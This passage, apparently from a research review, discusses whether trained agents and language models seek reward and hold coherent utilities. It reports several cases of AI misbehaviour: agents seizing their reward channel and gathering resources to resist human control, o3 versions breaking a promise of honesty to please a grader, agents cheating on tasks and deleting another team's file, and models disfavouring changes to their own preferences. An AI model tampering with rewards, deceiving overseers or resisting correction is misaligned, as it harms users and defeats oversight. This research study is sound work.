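AIXI does not model its own computer properly, but its hypotheses cover the process that produces its rewards. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that modeling this process would be dangerous in any sufficiently advanced agent that plans its actions and has to learn its goal from data such as rewards.

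"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a magic box whose screen displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer sends it to the agent as a reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the screen, as the developers intended, or whatever number the camera sees. These numbers have always matched, so the agent cannot tell from its history which explanation is right.

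The agent can test whether its reward depends on what the camera sees by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward becomes 1, the agent has learned that it does. A better camera doesn't solve the problem, because every reward has to reach the agent through some physical process, and the agent can always hypothesize that this process is its real goal.

The test can be worthwhile even if the agent strongly doubts the camera hypothesis. Suppose the agent gives the hypothesis a probability of 1%, but would gain 200 units of reward by controlling the camera if it were true. The test then has an expected gain of 2 units, so a rational agent will carry it out if doing so uses up less reward than that.

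An agent that controlled its reward would still have a use for more resources, because people might try to take the control back. Suppose it expects a million more steps with a reward of 1 each, and there is a 0.1% chance that people will soon regain control and cut off its reward. Halving that risk raises its expected total reward by 0.0005 × 1,000,000 = 500. Once its reward is at the maximum, the best use of any spare energy is to reduce the risk further. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy and leave none for growing food. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity probably would not survive the deployment of such an agent.

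The argument relies on assumptions that can be paraphrased as follows:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and plans rationally in the light of them.
- It does not start with a strong bias towards the goal its developers intended.
- Testing between the two explanations costs little, whichever of them is true.
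- An agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that we can't rule out on theoretical grounds.
- An advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

If each of these six has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%. They are probably not independent, since an agent that satisfies the first is more likely to satisfy the second and the last. The third is the hardest to assess because it concerns how a particular training method generalizes, which can't be inferred from a description of rational planning.

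Cohen and colleagues also discuss possible remedies, but they have concerns about all of them. Developers could make the agent optimize only for the near future, avoid risks, imitate people, or infer what people want from their behaviour. They could also use quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from the better actions a person might take instead of searching for the best one. Developers already use imitation to some extent, since most language models learn to imitate human text before any reinforcement learning.

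*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, examines which agents have a reason to tamper with their rewards. Suppose an agent gets a reward for each diamond it collects and could reprogram its reward function to count ordinary rocks. If it judges plans by the reward it would receive after the change, it has a strong reason to reprogram. But if it uses its present reward function, it would reject the plan, because it would end up with a pile of rocks and few diamonds. So even an agent that plans perfectly may have no reason to rewrite its reward function.

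### How reward changes a trained agent

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reasoning from agents like AIXI misdescribes what reinforcement learning does to a neural network. Future rewards are part of the formula AIXI uses to choose actions, whereas the usual training methods use reward to determine how a network's parameters change.

A single update of the simplest such method, called policy gradient, shows the difference. Suppose an agent in a corridor can go left or right, and its choice depends on two cues. The first cue, x₁, is 1 when the level continues to the right. The second, x₂, is 1 when there is a coin to the right and −1 when the coin is to the left. The agent multiplies each cue by a weight and adds them to get a score z, which determines its choice:

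z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Both weights start at 0, so the agent goes right half the time. Suppose both cues are 1, and the agent goes right, finds the coin and receives a reward R of 1. The algorithm changes each weight according to

new w = old w + R × (1 − P(right)) × x,

if we set the size of the training steps to 1. Each weight rises to 0 + 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In the same situation, z is now 1 and the agent goes right 73% of the time. With a reward of 0, nothing would have changed, and with a reward of −1, the probability would have fallen to 27%.

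The reward made the agent more likely to repeat what it had just done, whatever its reasons. But the agent's choice depends only on the cues and the weights. R is not one of the cues, and if the developers switch off the rewards, the agent still goes right just as often. It therefore doesn't have to represent, predict or want reward.

Turner also argues that training can strengthen only the computations that occur in the agent, so an agent that has never thought about reward has no such thoughts to strengthen. By the time it can understand how its training works, it may already care about something else. It might then avoid seizing its reward channel, because the resulting updates would change what it cares about. People often refuse addictive drugs for a similar reason, even if they expect them to feel wonderful.

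Turner accepts that an agent could come to value reward, but argues that we need a specific reason to expect it. We may have one for language models. The corridor agent starts with no concept of reward, but a language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about graders, tests and machine learning before its reinforcement learning begins. That text gives it a concept of the grader, as well as the concept of human wishes that Quintin Pope emphasized.

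### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In the corridor, the update raised both weights equally, although the developers cared only about the coin. If we move the coin to the left, z is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the agent is equally likely to go left or right. Suppose instead that the network registers the direction of the level twice as strongly, so that x₁ is 2. The same update then makes w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5. When the coin is on the left, z is 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the agent walks away from the coin 82% of the time.

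Lauro Langosco and colleagues found this kind of failure in much larger networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on a video game called CoinRun, where the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a rewarded coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

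In a second game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a very good strategy. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests. The agents kept collecting keys they could not use, and some tried to reach the picture of their collected keys at the edge of the screen.

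These are old results from small networks, but they are clear evidence that training doesn't always produce a reward maximizer, since an agent seeking reward would have gone to the coin. They are equally clear evidence that training doesn't always produce what developers intend. They are weaker evidence of how often either outcome occurs in other systems, because the researchers chose games in which two goals coincided.

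The agents missed the coin much less often when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in a few percent of the training levels. In the corridor, going right would earn no reward if the coin were on the left, so the updates would begin to favor the weight on the coin.

### An agent that learned to plan

The corridor agent reacts to cues without considering what will happen next, whereas the agent in Cohen's argument plans. If the usual training methods produced only reactive agents, the argument would not apply to those agents. Thomas Bush and colleagues showed in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that these methods can produce agents that plan, even when nobody builds planning into them.

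One study examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in model of the game or search procedure, but its design let it do several rounds of internal computation before each move.

The researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions showed a route for each box before the player moved. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the network dropped routes that turned out not to work. Its plans improved if it had extra time to compute before its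 first move.

Classifiers can detect information that a network contains but never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues altered the network's internal activity to represent a different route. The agent usually followed the new route, even when it was longer, so the plan was a cause of its behaviour. This goes beyond as-if maximization, since the agent compares possible actions by where they lead.

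The plans that the researchers found in the agent were about boxes and squares, not about the reward that the training algorithm received. So policy-gradient methods can strengthen planning as well as habits, and the planning can be aimed at something in the game.

### Language models that side with the grader

To find out whether a language model is aiming at reward, researchers need a situation where pursuing reward and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behaviour, as they did when Langosco moved the coin. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such situations by changing what models believed about their graders. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that gets high rewards without thinking about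 graders, as Turner described, is not reward-seeking by this definition.

The method uses made-up documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code, while users prefer another. In a second set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers train one copy of a model on each set and then ask both copies to write code. If each copy uses the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

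Setting the grader against users matters because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. The researchers found models reasoning this way in earlier trials that gave only one party's preferences. They also kept descriptions of AI behaviour out of the documents so that models couldn't imitate them. To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

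Højmark and colleagues then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so none of these versions was the model OpenAI released. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed little. If later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, we would expect those comparisons to have changed too.

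In the most striking test, the model had explicitly promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred completing the task. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

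| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

We can compare the versions by their odds. For the later version, the first belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by

(0.87 ÷ 0.13) ÷ (0.09 ÷ 0.91) ≈ 68,

compared with about 2 for the earlier version. The later version was therefore not just less honest. It kept its promise more often than the earlier version when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and its good behaviour depended much more on that belief.

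The 87% figure was close to the later version's rate before training on either set of documents, so the belief that honesty is rewarded caused most of the difference. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets also made honesty more salient in general, because the earlier version broke fewer promises after training on either one.

The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to this change. On the researchers' reward-seeking tests, an earlier and a later version both reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of runs. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. In one developer finding that the researchers review, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had distinct internal representations of environments that were easier and harder to cheat in. Suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so thinking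 about the grader seems to have helped it score well.

The study doesn't establish that o3 values reward for its own sake, because its definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that pleases its grader to avoid modification or to protect some other goal. The results come mostly from coding tasks, where reinforcement learning is intensive and graders are easy to imagine. The method can also miss reward-seeking, because some models recognized the conflict as a test. One o3 version reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

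### Why training can spread reward-seeking

Nobody trained those versions of o3 to side with the grader against their developers. One explanation uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. In its simplest form, when each type becomes more common in proportion to its success,

change in average trait = covariance of trait and success ÷ average success.

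Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 10% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 50% of the time. After one round of selection, the share of attempts with such reasoning is

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 11.8%.

Each round multiplies the odds by 0.60 ÷ 0.50 = 1.2, so the share would reach 81% after 20 rounds if the success rates stayed the same. If reasoning about the grader made success less likely, the same process would remove that reasoning.

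Training can reinforce a trait that doesn't itself earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which rewards depend only on the quality of an action, while a separate trait is more or less common among good actions. Traits spread when they went with high rewards and declined when they went with low ones, even though the reward function never changed. A model could learn to flatter in this way if its best answers happened to be its most flattering ones.

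In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It separates and measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several training methods and models. They aim to replace qualitative arguments about what training will produce with measurements, so that developers can act on the pressure that makes a bad trait spread instead of suppressing the trait afterwards. Turner and Cohen have mostly relied on qualitative arguments in their disagreement.

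Some traits are useful in only one environment, while others are useful in many. A tendency to run right helps in CoinRun but not in a coding task, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in both. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more diverse the training must be for it to become dominant.

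We can see why by giving the corridor agent a faint cue of strength x for whatever the grader will reward. Every environment also has its own cue of strength 1, such as the direction of a coin. Suppose training consists of one update in each of N environments, and ignore the fact that updates shrink as the agent becomes more confident. If an update adds c to the weight of an environment's own cue, it adds cx to the weight of the grader cue. After N updates, the grader cue contributes cNx × x = cNx² to the score, while each environment's own cue contributes only c. The grader cue is therefore stronger when

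N > 1 ÷ x².

With x = 0.2, this takes more than 25 environments, and with x = 0.1, more than 100. If all the updates happened in a single environment, that environment's own cue would contribute cN, and the grader cue's contribution would never match that.

This is a problem for the remedy that worked in CoinRun. Moving the coin around during training taught the agents not to run right regardless of where the coin was, because running right stopped earning rewards. But a model that correctly works out what the grader rewards keeps earning rewards in every environment. More varied training therefore removes many unintended goals but may strengthen reward-seeking, which Højmark and colleagues expect to increase for that reason. Developers would need graders that reward something different from what the model expects, or ways to detect and penalize reasoning about the grader.

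Training can also spread good traits. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved results on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour. The gains extended beyond the areas used in training and persisted when people tried to undermine them. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't push models in only one direction, but weaker evidence about their aims, because a model optimizing for its graders' approval would also do well on these tests.

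### How often agents cheat

Researchers can count how often a model cheats, whatever it is aiming at. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Models from more than one developer cheat, and on more than one kind of task, but the frequency varies enormously.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker's cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the range of rates.

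| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would get the same 4% score as one that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Differences in how careful companies are can't fully explain it either, since Google's models are both near the middle and at the bottom. Something about how developers build and train particular models makes a very large difference.

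A cheating rate does not measure reward-seeking. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, but also if it reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal's purpose or crosses a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The agent may have been careless about other people's work without considering a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model would not cheat if it expected the grader to notice and penalize the cheating, so a low rate could reflect either honest aims or an accurate expectation of being caught.

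### How closely trained agents resemble reward maximizers

Turner is right that training with rewards does not by itself produce an agent that wants reward. The policy-gradient update shows why, and the CoinRun agents are a counterexample to any general claim that such training does. Anyone who draws conclusions about a trained network from AIXI therefore has to explain how the network would acquire AIXI's goal.

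We now have part of that explanation for language models. They start with a concept of the grader, thinking about the grader can raise their scores, and training strengthens what raises their scores. The o3 results fit this account and would have been surprising if reward could never become part of what a model aims at. The results weaken the confident version of Turner's view, which says we expect reward-seeking only because we take the word "reward" too literally. But they don't contradict the mechanism behind that view, which also explains how reward-seeking grows.

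The later version of o3 is still very different from the agent in Cohen's argument. It broke a promise to complete a task, but did not try to keep control of its grader or gather resources to protect its score. It had little opportunity to do so in a coding test, and a model that cares only about its score on the current task would have little reason to. Cohen's agent also continues to receive rewards while it acts in the world, so there is a reward process it could seize. Most language models receive no rewards after training ends, so a reward-seeking model might behave unpredictably in use instead of pursuing reward.

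This difference could shrink if developers train agents continuously while they work, or reward them for the results of projects that last for months. An agent scored at the end of such a project would have the time and a reason to influence how people calculated its score. Researchers could look for early signs by letting models give up some reward on one task for control over how a grader scores the next. If later versions from the same training run gave up more reward for that control, they would be moving towards the agent that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe.

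## Whether language models have utility functions

The tests on o3 looked for one particular aim, pleasing a grader. Other researchers make no assumption about what a language model is aiming at. They ask it to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether a utility function fits its answers. A good fit could be a sign of any of four properties:

- *Consistent answers.* The model's choices rarely contradict one another.
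- *One stable ranking.* The same ranking fits its choices however researchers word or arrange the questions.
- *Motivation.* The model works to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.
- *Long-term pursuit.* It keeps working towards them through a task with many steps.

A language model could have consistent preferences without being motivated to act on them, or without pursuing them over the long term. Someone who ranks opera above football in every survey, but never goes to either, has a stable ranking that doesn't seem to motivate them. Forecasts that AI systems will gather resources or resist being switched off depend on motivation and long-term pursuit, because a system that only answered surveys consistently would do neither.

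### How researchers measure a model's utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with the letter of the one it would prefer. They asked most questions ten times and in both orders, because a model may answer differently on each attempt or favor whichever option comes first. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about a sample, concentrating on pairs the model seemed to value about equally.

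They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a noise level σ. The language model chooses as if it drew a utility for each outcome from a bell curve with that average and spread, then picked the higher one. The probability that it picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z.

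Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 0.8 and noise of 0.6, while a horse has an average of 0.2 and noise of 0.8. The noise in the difference between their utilities is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model picks the kayak with probability Φ(0.6) ≈ 0.73. Halving both noise levels would raise the probability to Φ(1.2) ≈ 0.88.

Fitting means finding the utilities and noise levels that best match the observed choices. There are two adjustable numbers for each of 500 outcomes, so a fairly good match could be an accident. The researchers therefore hold back some pairs and check whether the fitted utilities predict which option the model usually picks in those pairs.

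Some of the noise comes from temperature, a setting that researchers control. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the temperature determines how often it picks a word with a lower score. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this procedure is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of noisy choice. If the letter A scores 1 point more than B, the model picks A over B 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always picks A. But the equivalence holds for any single question, even if the model's scores change completely when the question is reworded, so experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

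### Consistency in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Utility functions were a better fit for the choices of models that did well on a broad test of knowledge. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes, compared with 25% if answers were random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at its expected utility, which a ranking of outcomes alone would not guarantee.

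Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, and no model fell below 0.889 on any of four subjects. Many of the choices were easy to predict, because three of the subjects involved numbers of people or animals saved, and the models nearly always ranked saving more of a group above saving fewer. But accuracy averaged 0.921 for political policies, where that pattern did not apply.

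Models also follow the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more consistently when they reason in writing before they answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found this in tests of several model families. With reasoning, the small model Qwen3-4B chose between a gamble and a sure amount almost exactly by average payoff, so it would take a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5. This may reflect its training more than its preferences, since comparing average payoffs is a textbook method that appears throughout its training data.

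Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments with different expected returns and risks, answering with a single letter. The choices were almost perfectly transitive. All twelve models were averse to risk, while Qwen3-4B was close to neutral in the other experiment. The two experiments described risk differently and only one allowed reasoning, so a model's attitude to risk may depend on how researchers ask about it.

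It is therefore well established that many models give consistent answers, at least on average. Consistency rises with scale, as believers in the coherence argument would predict, but exploitation is probably not the cause, since there is no sign that anyone penalized these models for circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models also have more similar utilities to one another, and suggest that overlapping training data is a reason. A model that gets better at learning the common opinions in its data would become more consistent without any pressure from money pumps. So the trend is better evidence that later models will be consistent than that exploitation will make them so.

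### Changes in wording and character

If a model has one stable ranking of outcomes, superficial changes to the questions shouldn't alter that ranking. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, changing the option labels and placing the questions after long passages of computer code. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals. This shows that these models' answers don't depend mostly on formatting, but some close choices could still have changed, even with a strong correlation across many outcomes.

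Other models are less stable. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated what models would pay for features such as a room with a view. Rewording the questions made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the estimates for Llama 3.3 70B varied so much that some were negative, as if it would pay to avoid the view. The effect of wording also depends on the type of question. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), wording moderately affected what models reported about their own values but barely affected their decisions in concrete scenarios.

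Some sensitivity to context is reasonable. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt contained cues of pleasure, such as calling the purchase a special treat, than when it contained practical cues. This resembles Sen's example of the guest who leaves the last apple, because a treat and an ordinary purchase are different outcomes.

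A model's own ranking is also distinct from its estimate of somebody else's. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to put numbers on a user's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to shop for them, but the inconsistency could lie in how models guess at a person's tastes rather than in the models' own rankings.

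Role-play changes how a language model ranks outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was an American politician, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. Tak and colleagues found that telling Qwen3-4B to feel afraid almost stopped it from gambling, however good the odds were. One network can therefore produce many orderly rankings, and the one researchers usually measure may belong to the helpful assistant that developers train models to play.

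Further training can also replace the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated assembly of citizens, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have whatever attitude to risk they specified. The assistant's ranking still matters, because most people use the assistant, but these results make it harder to predict which ranking, if any, would guide a model in a situation unlike its training.

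### Orderly averages of disorderly choices

Choices that depend on the order of the options are much harder to reconcile with a utility function than choices that depend on a change of character, because the order gives no reason to prefer either option. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with no clear favourite often picked A every time, or B every time, whichever outcome it stood for. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the only permitted answers are A and B. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict other choices better.

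In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) show what averaging can conceal. They gave GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and Grok pairs of stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. The stories covered seven principles. Each model made 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders, for a total of 60 sets. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, without letting it reason first.

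In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the more probable answer to every question. With seven principles and 21 pairs, a model that answered at random would manage this with probability

7! ÷ 2²¹ ≈ 1 in 416,

so the models were far from random. But they followed the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the way the choices violated one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the sixth worst.

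After the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a single ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. An invented example with three options shows how averaging can create order that wasn't there:

| Choice | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A over C | 40% | 100% | 70% |

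In the original order, the model usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the reversed order, it usually picks B over A, C over B, and A over C. Yet the averages across the two orders fit the ranking A, B, C perfectly.

Zhou and Ackerman, like Mazeika and colleagues, average over the order of the options, so their results show that a model's *average* answers are consistent. This is weaker than showing that a single ranking produces each answer. The difference matters less if order effects become rare in larger models, as Mazeika and colleagues report. Models might also answer more consistently if they could reason first, which Wasson and colleagues did not allow.

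Forced choices can also hide preferential gaps. An agent with a gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would have to answer A or B, and the Thurstonian model would represent its indecision as two similar utilities. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses questions that also allow the answers "equal preference" and "depends / cannot decide".

### Whether one noisy ranking is enough

If a model has a single ranking and its inconsistencies are just noise, the noise should follow a pattern. Suppose it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. A is further above C than B is, so the model should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity:

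if P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½, then P(A over C) ≥ the larger of the two.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this condition on seven open models. The models compared jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. All seven violated the condition on all four tasks by more than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order fixed. But the excess was sometimes trivial. The average shortfall in P(A over C) exceeded the amount expected from noise by 0.02 percentage points for one model on cities, and by 9.2 for another on the runaway car.

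Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking could produce these choices, whatever the noise. That is too strong, because their condition assumes that every option is equally noisy. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, but A and B have noise of 0.6 while C has noise of 2.5. By the Thurstonian formula,

P(A over B) ≈ 0.88, P(B over C) ≈ 0.65 and P(A over C) ≈ 0.78.

The condition fails because the last figure is below 0.88, even though there is only one ranking. This happens because C varies so much that it sometimes beats even the best option. Mazeika and colleagues' model gives each outcome its own noise, so violations of this kind don't refute it.

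Circular majorities are a bigger problem for the Thurstonian model. In that model, the option with the higher average utility wins more than half the time at any noise level, so majority choices can't form a circle. But GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how common such circles are.

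One proposed explanation is that a model switches between several rankings, like a person whose tastes vary. Assuming several rankings often predicted held-out choices better than assuming a single one. On the runaway-car task, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had about five rankings, while one was enough for Gemma 4 31B. But Gemma 4 31B also violated strong stochastic transitivity on that task, so switching can't be the whole explanation.

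Multiple rankings also do not have to reflect competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two of its rankings by population and 41st in its main one. It was evidently confused about Denver, and some apparent conflicts between moral values may be similar confusion. Wasson and colleagues also found that only 13 of their 60 sets fitted any mixture of transitive rankings. They used different models and questions, so multiple rankings may explain the behavior of some models but not others.

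### Whether preferred outcomes motivate a model

To find out whether models care about the outcomes they rank highly, Zhou and Ackerman offered outcomes as prizes. A model wrote two versions of an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work was judged the best. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking for one version and from the bottom third for the other. Three other language models then compared the two versions without being told about the prizes.

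| Comparison | Share of wins for the version named first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging the model to do its best against no urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The shares leave out ties, and in the comparison of preferred and low-ranked outcomes, only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs had a winner. If each tie counts as half a win, even the top of the interval is an advantage of less than 2 percentage points across all pairs, so any motivating effect in these tasks was very small.

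The control experiments rule out several mundane explanations. Urging the models improved their work, so they weren't already doing their best. Their work got worse when the outcomes were harmful, so they weren't ignoring the sentence about the prize. Larger differences in utility had no reliable effect, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays.

Training could still explain the result even if the preferences aren't empty. Developers want models to work equally well for every customer, and a model that has learned to do so might not try harder for a cause it ranks highly. Human professionals often behave this way. A good translator, for example, doesn't save their best work for clients whose charities they admire. The model may also doubt that the sponsor exists. Training probably explains the effect of harmful outcomes too, since Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes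 that developers had likely trained models to oppose.

Preferences do seem to affect some other kinds of behaviour. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models chose their highest-utility option over 60% of the time when they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. These answers are still stated choices, so they are closer to the original survey responses than to a measure of effort. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' refusals and donation advice followed their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

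Zhou and Ackerman infer that misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable for the models they tested, which did not include the most advanced ones, if the concern is that a model will secretly work harder for its own causes. But a model can also do harm through the advice it gives or the way it allocates resources, without any extra effort. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A model that allocated medical supplies by that ranking would do harm whether or not the ranking motivated it.

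Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. This is relevant to worries about AI systems that resist retraining, but giving such a future low utility is very different from acting to prevent it, and Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that the models acted to prevent it.

### Pursuit over many steps

An essay takes one reply, whereas pursuing an outcome over a long task means making choices now for the sake of later ones. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses three games that come closer to such a task. In each, players' private interests conflict with the group's, and in one, the players share a resource that they can exhaust.

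A model that takes too much from a shared resource might be selfish, or it might not foresee that the resource will run out. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate how much a model values its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment, and separately estimate how it makes decisions. Their method allows for a model that looks only one round ahead, repeats its last move out of habit or sometimes chooses at random.

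Preferences measured by standard questionnaires did not consistently predict how the models played the games. But preferences estimated from one game did help predict choices in the others, which suggests that something fairly stable, which the questionnaires did not capture, guided the models' choices. Play in these games is better evidence than survey answers that models pursue their preferences, because the models had to act on their priorities while another player responded.

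Consistency across games is weaker evidence that language models have goals of their own. Abels and colleagues assigned the models 24 different characters, with instructions about what to care about, and the estimated priorities broadly followed those instructions. The models may have been playing a role consistently from game to game. Similarly, an AI agent that spends all day on a software project is pursuing a goal over many steps, but a user gave it that goal. Its success is little evidence of whether it would work towards the outcomes it ranks highest if nobody asked it to.

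## Whether more capable agents are more coherent

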